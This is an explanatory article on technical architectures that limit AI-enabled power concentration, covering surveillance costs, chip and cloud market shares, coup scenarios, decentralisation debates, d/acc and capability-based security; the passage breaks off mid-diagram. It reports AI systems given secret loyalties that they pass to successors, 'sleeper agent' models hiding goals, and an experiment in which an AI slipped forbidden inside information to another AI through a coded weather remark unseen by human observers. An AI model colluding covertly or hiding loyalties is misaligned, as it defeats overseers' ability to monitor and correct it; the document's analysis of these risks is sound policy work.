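# Technical architectures that limit the concentration of digital power enabled by AI

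## How AI can concentrate digital power

Technical architectures that limit the concentration of digital power are ways of building computer systems so that no single company, official or state can use them to watch, direct or shut out everyone else. They include operating systems that give each program only the access its task needs, AI models that people run on their own machines, and controls that require several parties to approve a computer's drastic actions. Many of these ideas are older than modern AI, but AI makes them more important because it increases what one party can do with a system it controls.

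Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Digital power is exercised through computers that those others rely on. It is concentrated at control points, which are places in a digital system from which one party can observe, direct or cut off many others, such as the administrator's account of a hospital network or the server that carries every message of a chat service. Stead and Hobbs call an outcome "extreme" only if a small group uses AI to disempower most people in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. A provider that reads its customers' files falls far short of that, but it also acts through a control point, and engineers can sometimes move or remove control points.

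Computers have both concentrated and dispersed power in the past. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, describes the large, expensive IBM machines of the 1960s and the Californian hobbyists whose push for small, cheap computers led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI has so far concentrated computing in ever larger data centres, because developers get better models by spending more on computing power, data and electricity. The essay warns that concentration could be the default path but says it is not inevitable.

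### Four routes to concentration

One way AI can concentrate digital power is by making mass surveillance cheap. As an illustration, suppose a messaging company holds the messages of a million people who each send forty a day. A clerk who reads one message every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so reading everything would take almost 14,000 clerks. If each message averages thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) and a language model costs an assumed ten US cents per million tokens, the model could read a day's messages for $120. The instructions to the model and its answers would add to the cost, but even ten times as much would be no more than the wages of a small office. Stead and Hobbs count this kind of mass surveillance, and the targeted repression it permits, among the ways AI could disempower people politically. System design can limit such surveillance because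 a model needs readable text. A company that never holds its users' messages in readable form can't use a model to read them, though it may still see who writes to whom.

A few AI providers can gain power over the customers who depend on them, even without spying on them. Over a million British businesses and public bodies use Microsoft's business software, with about 20 million monthly users, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with SMS under DMCC Act* (the CMA is the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator). A town council that gets its documents, email and AI assistant from one supplier is in a weak position when that supplier raises a price or withdraws a feature. Besides refusing service, an AI provider can quietly replace the model behind a product or change the model's standing instructions, and the customer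 sees only that the answers have changed. Better architecture can make it easier to leave a supplier, and no supplier can change a model overnight if it runs on the council's own computer, but architecture can't create a second manufacturer of advanced chips.

The third route is to use AI labour to replace people who might have refused to take part. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The leaders of such undertakings have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, builds on the same observation and names three risk factors: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and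 exclusive access to AI abilities that help someone take power. "Loyal" here means only that developers have trained a system to put one person's or group's wishes ahead of other considerations.

Singular loyalty is a risk when AI systems loyal to one leader replace people who could have refused that leader's orders. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has checked rulers throughout history. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival rushes to buy robots to replace human soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Even a partly automated army could pose this risk, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces from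 intervening.

Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, because it expects developers to face pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. It worries that leaders can invoke legitimate authority, that "correct" behaviour in a constitutional crisis is hard to specify, and that wars and emergencies cut scrutiny short. A technical rule that certain orders need a second person's approval would help. But someone has to adopt that rule, and the head of state who wants obedient robots may also be the person who approves their specification.

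The fourth route is AI systems that serve a few insiders, either because the systems are secretly loyal to them or because nobody else may use them. Forethought imagines a government project in 2030 whose director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which pass it on to later generations, and eventually the army deploys drones and tanks that serve him. Researchers have already built part of this mechanism in the laboratory by creating "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. Its concern is that AI could do that work, with fewer colleagues around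 to notice. Outside auditors might also lack the access, or the equally strong AI, that they need to find the loyalty, although Forethought grants that detection methods will improve too. An architecture can guard against tampering by recording who approved a model and proving that nobody has altered it since, but this doesn't help if the approved version already contained the loyalty.

Exclusive access, the other form of this fourth route, matters even where no army has deployed AI. Forethought argues that rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had the same systems for planning, persuasion and hacking. It warns that the number of leading projects may shrink because training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each project. Employees today often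 use versions with few safety restrictions months before the public gets a more restricted one, but an executive could cite secrecy to reserve the strongest systems for himself, then use them to plant loyalties in AI systems that nobody else has the means to detect.

This risk depends on AI abilities well beyond those of 2025. Forethought states that all three factors assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that the two concerned with loyalty also assume wide deployment in powerful institutions. Forethought argues from scenarios and comparisons with past coups, which make the danger plausible but don't establish how likely it is. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but also lists reasons power may not become so concentrated: AI research may not accelerate itself, lagging developers may catch up, and commercial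 competition may keep strong models available to many actors.

### Who holds the chips, the clouds and the models

Competition on that scale is hard to find in the hardware. Stead and Hobbs cite an 83% share for Nvidia of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and a share of about 90% for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in the most advanced semiconductors. Both figures are second-hand. For ownership there is a more direct source in Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip purchases. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at roughly a quarter and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, leaving out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.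 (Stead and Hobbs give three companies over two-thirds of the total, which is difficult to square with Epoch's 71% for five.)

The companies that train the leading models often rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Where the computing power comes from |
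|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's data centres |

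The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Google's roughly 5 million is a quarter of the world total, so these five developers used roughly 30% of it, with a wide margin of error. Epoch chose the five because they were at the frontier, so the table can't show how many others are close behind. It does show that Google, which competes with Anthropic, is also one of its two main suppliers of computing. The cost of entry also keeps rising. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

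Three companies take most of the revenue in cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing over the internet. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of their market shares in the third quarter of 2026: Amazon Web Services had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The market totalled $167.7 billion that quarter, up from the $143 billion that Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gave for the previous quarter. AI-specific services now make up around a third of the market.

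Even without a monopoly, a provider with a 26% share has a hold on its customers because leaving is difficult, and regulators have concentrated on that difficulty. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* notes that neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds; the Commission relied partly on lock-in and high switching costs. Amazon disputes the Commission's view, and its spokesperson said in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’* that European customers have more choice and lower prices than ever.

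According to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026), a July 2025 inquiry by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British cloud market and that customers switched extremely rarely. In March 2026 the CMA nevertheless declined to open formal investigations into either cloud business, because both companies had reduced their charges for moving data out and made their services easier to connect. It did pursue Microsoft's business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling on whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which would allow special rules.

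### Keys, signatures and trusted code

Market shares tell us which companies are large. To find the control points inside a system one needs a few technical terms.

An encryption key is a long secret number that software uses to scramble data, so that nobody without the right key can recover the original in any useful time. Whoever holds the key can read the data, wherever it is stored. A cloud company can store a hospital's records for decades and learn nothing about their contents if only the hospital has the key. But ordinary processing requires unscrambled data, which is a problem if the hospital wants the company's computers to analyse the records.

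Digital signatures use pairs of keys, one that the owner keeps private and one that the owner publishes. Software computes a signature from a file and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Phones typically install a system update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. This keeps criminals out, but it also makes the manufacturer's private key a control point over every phone of that make.

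The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For a private chat, that means at least the app, the phone's operating system and its processor. It also includes the update mechanism, which will install any software with the right signature. "Trusted" here means only that the user has to rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. The smaller the base, the better the chance that somebody can check all of it.

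An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Others can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't take back the copies. Users still need a powerful enough computer, and the developer still decides whether to publish the next version.

### Spreading machines and spreading control

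Companies and enthusiasts call very different systems "decentralised". In a 2017 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), separated three meanings of the word. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), a paper on organisations that run on blockchain software, restates them. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many computers make up the system. Political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns whether the interface and data form a single whole. Buterin's test for this, quoted in *Triple-entry Accounting, Blockchain and Next of Kin* (2021), is whether both halves would keep running as independent units if the system were cut in half, users and providers included.

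A bank with computers in every branch is architecturally decentralised but politically highly centralised, because one organisation controls them all. The same is true, on a larger scale, of a cloud provider with data centres on several continents. Control can also become concentrated again after it has been spread out. Bitcoin lets anybody contribute a machine, yet *Triple-entry Accounting, Blockchain and Next of Kin* observes that its miners, who add entries to the ledger, have gathered into pools. Logical centralisation is a separate matter. If a shared ledger is cut in half, each half may go on adding entries, but the two will soon disagree, however many independent people run them.

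a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, from an investment firm that backs blockchain companies, argues that only the political sense is worth keeping, since engineers already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for systems that survive the loss of a machine. Security researchers had come to a similar view. *SoK* (2018), a survey of ledgers for voting, adopts a definition by Troncoso, Isaakidis, Danezis and Halpin, in which several authorities control different components and no single one has the full trust of all the others. Decentralisation in this sense means spreading control of a system over independent parties, and spreading machines alone does not achieve it. The machines still matter a little more than a16z allows, though. If ten independent organisations keep their servers in one building, its owner can unplug them all.

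A party can also lose one kind of control over a system while keeping others. For example, if only the sender and recipient of a chat message hold its keys, the company that runs the service can't read it. But the company still writes the app, so it decides what the next update does, and it still runs the servers, so it can close one account or the whole service. Calling a system "decentralised" or "secure" doesn't specify who has each kind of control. Three questions are more useful for assessing a mechanism that is supposed to disperse power. Who holds the data in readable form or has the keys to it? Who decides what the system does, and whose signature or order is enough to change it? Who can switch it off, for one person or for everyone?

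## The argument for spreading control instead of centralising it

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued for spreading control of advanced AI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), a paper from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies emerging technologies. Many people who worry about advanced AI would instead give more control to the right single party, either one well-guarded project or one international body, which would build the most powerful systems and keep everybody else away from them. The paper was a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* considers an AI that passes human intelligence so suddenly that it takes over the world before anyone can react. Bostrom put most of his hope in giving that AI the right top-level goal.

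The argument for spreading control rests on three claims. Civilisation is already a superintelligence, and it serves human interests fairly well. Anyone able to constrain one dominant AI could instead help deploy many AIs that check each other. Those checks will hold only if the computers running these AIs are secure.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Peterson and colleagues measure intelligence by the problems a thing can solve. They borrow a thought experiment that Miller and Eric Drexler published in 1988, in which an observer puts something in a box, passes problems and rewards in through a window, and sees what comes back. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A person will solve a broader range of problems, and an industrial civilisation will solve a vastly broader range. By this measure, civilisation is far more intelligent than any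 of its members, and machines already supply part of its intelligence.

Peterson and colleagues argue that civilisation works through requests. A shopper asks a baker for bread, or a program requests a file from an operating system, and the other party usually responds because the exchange suits both sides. Voluntary exchanges tend to be what economists call Pareto-preferred, making at least one person better off and nobody worse off, because anyone who expects to lose can decline. Civilisation therefore tends to grow in a certain direction, which the paper calls a tropism, but it has no utility function, or single score that it maximises. Peterson and colleagues see this as a source of safety, because the system can serve many different wants without anyone first settling what humanity really wants. The designer of one all-powerful AI would have to settle that question, which philosophers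 have failed to do for thousands of years.

They concede that all this works imperfectly. Two people can agree on a deal that harms a third, and consent means little to someone with nowhere else to go, such as the town council with a single software supplier. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, similarly complains that people can in principle avoid Apple, Google and Microsoft, but hardly anyone has the time and technical knowledge to do so. So the claim about civilisation applies to a world where people have alternatives, and part of the case for the architectures is that they might provide some.

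Peterson and colleagues also argue that civilisation has already survived superintelligences, in the form of large corporations and states. This argument is weaker, because corporations consist of people, who work at human speed and sometimes refuse orders. Peterson and colleagues accept the point about speed, at least for tasks that an organisation can't divide among many workers. Civilisation has not yet had to cope with organisations that have neither limit.

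### One constrained AI or many

The central step in the argument is that if designers can make a breakthrough AI pursue the right goal, they have enough control over it to stop it from seizing the world. They could then use the breakthrough to produce many systems, which different parties would deploy at the same time for different ends, with none able to dominate. Even a perfectly designed dominant AI would be a benevolent dictator. Peterson and colleagues compare spreading control with a change in political philosophy, which advanced when philosophers who had for centuries asked who should rule began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler at all.

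This argument is persuasive to someone who thinks that designers can control one AI but must choose its goal well. It is not persuasive to someone who thinks they will fail to control even one, since many uncontrolled systems are not obviously better than one. Designers who could spread control might also choose not to. A company that has just gained a decisive lead has good reasons to keep it, and the argument does not show that the company would share it.

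The paper bases its checks on what economists call a principal-agent relationship, in which one party (the principal) asks another (the agent) to act for it and can't be sure the agent will do so faithfully. It lists six techniques: choosing the agent, inspecting its internals, limiting what it may do, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to schedule operations. It could test several, let the winner see the theatre calendar but not the patients' records, and pay for a rival supplier's system to look for odd results. The hope is that these checks won't all fail at once, though any one of them can.

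They might fail together if the AIs collude, a worry the same group has since taken up. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates a book that Duettmann wrote with Miller and Peterson. Its chapter on AI, also published separately as Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft, told it not to disclose this, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked for investment advice on Microsoft, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human observers didn't understand the hint, but a second AI worked out the hidden news and based its advice on it. The chapter adds that AI agents may one day read each other's source code and prove how the other will behave, which people can't do, and that they might then cooperate better with one another than with humans.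 It offers no worked-out remedy and suggests that society may have to develop one gradually.

*Gaming the Future* also argues that a plan for one dominant AI can provoke war merely because others find it credible. A nuclear-armed state that believes a rival is a year away from an AI that could conquer the world has a reason to attack now, even if the rival's project would have failed. If no project could take over, no state would have this reason to strike. But spreading control doesn't remove every incentive to strike first. The 2017 paper proposed a shared defence against weapons built by advanced nanotechnology. All sides would have to deploy it at the same time, and the paper admitted that whoever was ready first might strike instead. Peterson and colleagues saw "no simple answer" to this.

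The later version is modelled on the United States Constitution, which limits each official's powers and sets institutions against one another, accepting slower government in order to avoid tyranny. AIs would have a similar interest in following the rules as long as each was a small part of a much larger world. The Foresight Institute warns that if one entity grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger, the general expectation that dealings will be voluntary could collapse. No AI developer is near that size, but the five at the frontier already use too much of the world's AI computing power to count as small players.

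### Why the computers must be secure

Even if the first advanced AI is confined to a box it can't escape, Peterson and colleagues expect the knowledge of how to build one to spread, so that other people will build their own and release them. After that, only the rules that other computers enforce can restrain these AIs. A bank's computer, for example, refuses any transfer that lacks the customer's signature. A rule no longer restrains an AI that can take over the computer enforcing it, so an AI that could break into everyone's machines would face no checks, however many rivals it had started with.

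The paper claims that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques, including capability-based security, since the 1960s and 1970s, and that adoption is the harder problem. Secure computers would not be enough, though. The Foresight Institute quotes philosopher Toby Ord on other ways an AI might gain power, such as blackmailing leaders or developing new weapons. The institute replies that computer security is the main concern only while AI has no physical machinery to act through, and that physical machines would also need to keep each other in check.

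### Defence and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) makes a similar argument about governments. It quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot had limited attention and officials who carried out his will imperfectly, which left people some freedom. AI could remove those limits. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that the same management technology would let a political elite of 500 repress a whole country.

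Buterin's programme, d/acc, stands for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to build technology quickly, but to favour technology that helps people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He links defence to freedom because people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. His example is Switzerland, where the cantons keep much of the power and mountains make invasion difficult, though he also gives some of the credit to Swiss political strategy. Similarly, quick vaccines weaken the case for compulsory public-health measures, and secure software reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch every hacker.

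Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) tests its programme by removing one part at a time. Without the preference for defence, decentralised technology may prevent dictatorship by one particular group, but where attack is easy there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and holding power permanently. Humans as a whole would also be exposed to AIs. Without decentralisation, safety depends on a central authority that may be the source of the danger. Buterin mentions Covid, which research funded by several governments may have caused, though this is disputed. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats and keeps developing gets ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a time, as it has so far with nuclear non-proliferation.

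Nielsen admires the programme but doubts that anyone can sort technologies neatly into defensive and offensive. Many nuclear-armed states described their bombs as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin had already replied, in effect, that "freedom" is also imprecise but still a useful idea. That reply seems fair for air filters but less so for software that finds security flaws, because such software helps whichever side runs it first.

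Nielsen also has a more practical worry, that markets supply too little safety. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he asks how d/acc would change such incentives. *d/acc* proposes new ways of funding projects that benefit everybody but have no obvious business model. It also proposes legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks on its way to causing a catastrophe. A hospital, for example, would then have a financial reason to secure its network.

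The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on what happens when powerful institutions no longer need people's work, argues that anyone who cares about liberty should work on preventing AI disasters. The best argument for centralising control is the fear that the spread of powerful AI could help somebody cause a disaster. After a serious AI accident, voters might accept measures that are politically impossible today, such as a national project with sole control of advanced AI, and history gives little reason to expect the people in charge to give that power back. The essays recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and using AI to rewrite old, insecure code. No single measure would stop every threat, but one might stop a threat that another missed.

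Some of these measures create control points of their own. The Intelligence Curse proposes that governments require DNA companies to verify who their customers are, and that purchases of dangerous biological materials be tracked. This would combine loose control of AI with tight control of a few physical supplies. The combination is not fully decentralised, but it may be a good trade-off, since most people never order DNA.

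### The case for a central guardian

Bostrom made the best-known argument for centralising control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, he considers a technology that would let ordinary individuals cause mass destruction. The world might then survive only under something like his "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. *The Intelligence Curse* treats this as a proposal, while Buterin treats it as a hypothetical scenario. Nielsen calls such technologies "recipes for ruin", meaning threats to civilisation that would be trivial to make if people knew how. He thinks the only sensible policy is probably to keep everyone ignorant of them.

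Buterin and The Intelligence Curse reply that the guardian would itself be a danger. Few people seem to trust any candidate. In all nine polls that Buterin ran on Twitter, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it, though Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers are the sort of people who dislike central control. The reply holds even if defence is no easier than attack, but it doesn't solve the problem, because recipes for ruin could exist even if a guardian would be dangerous. Peterson and colleagues come closer to a solution with automated monitors that reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. d/acc has no answer to a recipe for ruin that neither monitoring nor defence can stop, which is why Nielsen withholds his full support.

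The objection from misuse does not depend on such extreme technology. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request for help with a biological weapon, close the customer's account, and correct a mistake for all users on the same day, but a developer that has published the weights can do none of this. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and Buterin himself calls the need to do so only a "speed-bump". The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose that a hundred million people use such a model, one in a million tries to start an epidemic with its help, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the hundred attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

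The usual reply is to make each attempt less likely to succeed. If screening, vaccines and clean air cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the overall chance falls to about 1%. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that AI can make pandemics easier to engineer but can't supply the materials or the laboratory skill, so defenders can concentrate on those. This reply depends on defence being easier than attack, or at least on defenders being ready before attackers are.

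Buterin also replies that secrecy doesn't last. What needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so a guardian who relies on restricting access must eventually police laptops. The 2017 paper offers some support. It describes how less skilled attackers reused Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated malicious programs of its time, once others understood how it worked. But the example also supports caution, because those attackers could never have built Stuxnet themselves. If secrecy lasts five years, defenders can do a lot in that time.

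A sudden lead by one developer would also threaten the argument for spreading control. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one, although their picture of AIs growing up gradually within civilisation fits a slow takeoff much better. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin says his experience with Ethereum makes him fear that a balance among many AIs is "an inherently unstable equilibrium", because many markets are natural monopolies and an AI that improves itself could quickly pull ahead. Nielsen agrees and is "very skeptical" of arguments that rely on several centres of power.

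The Foresight Institute answers that the aim should be to make a market of specialist AIs more useful than one all-purpose AI, but nobody can order that result and it may not happen. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Buterin proposes mandatory diffusion, which would require leading developers to share technology they would rather keep to themselves. This would reduce their lead directly, but it needs a government strong enough to compel them. Whatever they share also reaches attackers as well as defenders, so the policy is safe only where defence has the advantage.

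Buterin found the objection based on short AI timelines the most compelling he received. His critics in the AI safety community expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years later, too soon to secure the world's computers or redesign its public health systems. In *d/acc*, he proposes liability first and, if that isn't enough, a way for several international bodies to pause most industrial AI computing for a year or two. He calls both stopgaps. A pause would work even where attack is easier than defence, but it would achieve little in the long run unless better defences were ready when it ended.

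*The Intelligence Curse* used METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete to estimate that, on the trend at the time, AI was almost seven years from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. That estimate is out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that the length of task AI could do at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.2 months, compared with about seven months in METR's measurements for 2019–2025. The faster pace would cut the estimate from almost seven years to a little over four. Peterson and colleagues advised choosing strategies that work whether advanced AI comes early or late, but their own strategy requires much of the world to replace its software foundations, so it is far better suited to a late arrival.

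### Whether defence is easier than attack

The answer probably differs by field. In biology, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect billions of bodies they can't redesign. Defences that need no cooperation from the public, such as air filters, help, but somebody first has to install them in a great many buildings.

Computers give defenders a better chance, because people design the whole system. No attacker, however intelligent, can exploit a flaw that isn't there. The Foresight Institute describes this as security that doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, still takes a lot of specialised work, according to The Intelligence Curse, but AI may reduce that work. Such proofs rest on assumptions, however. Peterson and colleagues note that the security of even the best-verified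 operating-system core depends on how accurately its proof models the hardware.

Old software favours the attacker. *The Intelligence Curse* expects the greatest danger where organisations with little technical skill maintain old code that runs physical infrastructure, because AI would let attackers put far more effort into each target than human hackers could. As evidence that defence can work, Buterin's *My techno-optimism* points to the hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency that anyone who broke into the owners' wallets could steal anonymously. Thieves have taken some of it, but most has been safe for over a decade. But those wallets protect a narrow kind of asset, and their owners know that thieves are after it. A hospital or power company has to defend thousands of ordinary programs on ordinary operating systems, which Peterson and colleagues judged in 2017 to be the attacker's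 easiest way in.

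## Capability-based security

Ordinary operating systems are the attacker's easiest way in partly because they give each program far more access than it needs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On every widely used operating system of the time, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could also search the user's email for secrets and sell them without breaking any of the system's rules. Phones have since put tighter limits on apps, but a desktop program can still typically open any file its user can. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that program can open those files too.

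In capability-based security, a program by default can do nothing to the rest of the system until it receives a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The term does not refer here to an AI model's abilities. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced it in 1966, and *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) gives their definition as an object's name paired with the rights to access it. The aim is least authority, meaning that a program receives only the access its task requires.

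### One request through two systems

Suppose a hospital has a program that draws up staff rotas and needs to read the calendar of the operating theatres. The hospital's permissions might look like this:

| | Theatre calendar | Patient records | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota program | read | none | none |
| Records program | read | read, write | none |
| Payroll program | none | none | read, write |

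A system with access-control lists stores this table by column, so each resource has a list of who may use it. To read the calendar, the rota program gives the operating system the file's name, "theatre-calendar". The operating system looks up the account the program is running under and opens the file if that account is on the calendar's list. Permission comes from the account, which the program never mentions, and not from the name, which anyone can type.

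A capability system stores the table by row. Each running program has its own list of references, which the operating system keeps in memory that the program can't write to. Whoever started the rota program put a read-only reference to the calendar in, say, slot 3. When the program requests a read through slot 3, the operating system uses the reference in that slot to read the calendar. It doesn't search for a name or check whose account the program is running under. The rota program can't request the patient records, because it has no reference to them.

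The reference is unforgeable because the program can choose a slot number but can't change what is in the slot. Some programming languages give the same guarantee inside a single program because, unlike C++, they don't let code turn an ordinary number into a reference. The seL4 kernel and the CHERI processor design are more recent ways of enforcing this guarantee.

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, already contains both styles. Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that copy a file:

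```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the second, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access. `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but only because Unix gives that authority to every program the user runs. A capability system mostly just removes the first way of giving a program access to files.

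### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is permission a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not its task needs it. It can cause harm even when the program is not malicious. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in that directory.

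SYSX also contained BILL, the file that stored customers' bills. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

It is hard to say what Tymshare should have fixed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became dangerous only when the compiler received extra permission. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more later. It could have refused to write that output anywhere in SYSX, but some customers might have had a legitimate right to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. However, some programs soon needed more than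 two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

According to Hardy, the compiler was a deputy acting for two parties and had no way to specify whose authority it was using. In a capability system, the compiler would start with a reference to the statistics file, and the customer would supply a reference to the debugging file instead of a name. A customer without a reference to BILL could not supply it as the debugging file. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a similar fix on ordinary Unix, in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

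Hardy had feared that all these references would fill the computer's storage. But his company's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. This is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, since Hardy was describing his own company's product.

Capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of safety from these attacks. It requires that, for each sensitive location in memory, the attacker either can't affect what ends up there or could have written the same thing there directly. With capabilities, a simplified version of the compiler passes this test. But a web server that copies a visitor's input into a database that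 only the server may change still fails it, because the visitor controls what goes in even though the server uses its own reference to the right database.

Rajani and colleagues conclude that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, but can fail when the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. Restricting what programs may do could rule out these cases, but would make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. The alternative is to track which values an attacker may have influenced, which adds work while the program runs. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents, but if an agent acts on strangers' text, an attacker can still influence what it writes using references it already has.

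### What a program can ever reach

Programs by different people often have to work together, and Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, warns that they may instead interfere with each other destructively. The object-capability model limits this interference by treating each running piece of software as an object with its own code and its own references. An object can affect the rest of the system only by sending messages along references it holds. Apart from the references that exist when the system starts, it can obtain one in three ways:

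- **Creation:** an object that creates another receives the only reference to it.
- **Endowment:** the creator can give the new object some of the references that it holds itself.
- **Introduction:** an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a message containing a reference to the other.

Miller and Shapiro sum up the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If the objects form two groups with no path between them, no series of messages can connect the groups. The rules also exclude some common programming features, such as shared global variables through which two objects can communicate even if neither has a reference to the other. Standard Java allows such variables, so it falls outside the model.

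Suppose that Desktop, the program that starts other programs for a user, has started a planner. The arrows below are references. (Desktop also has references to the calendar and the folder, which the drawing omits.)

```
Desktop ---> Planner ---> Calendar reader ---> Calendar
   |            |
   |            +-------> Folder writer -----> Reports folder
   |
   +-------> Mailbox
   |
   +-------> Patient records
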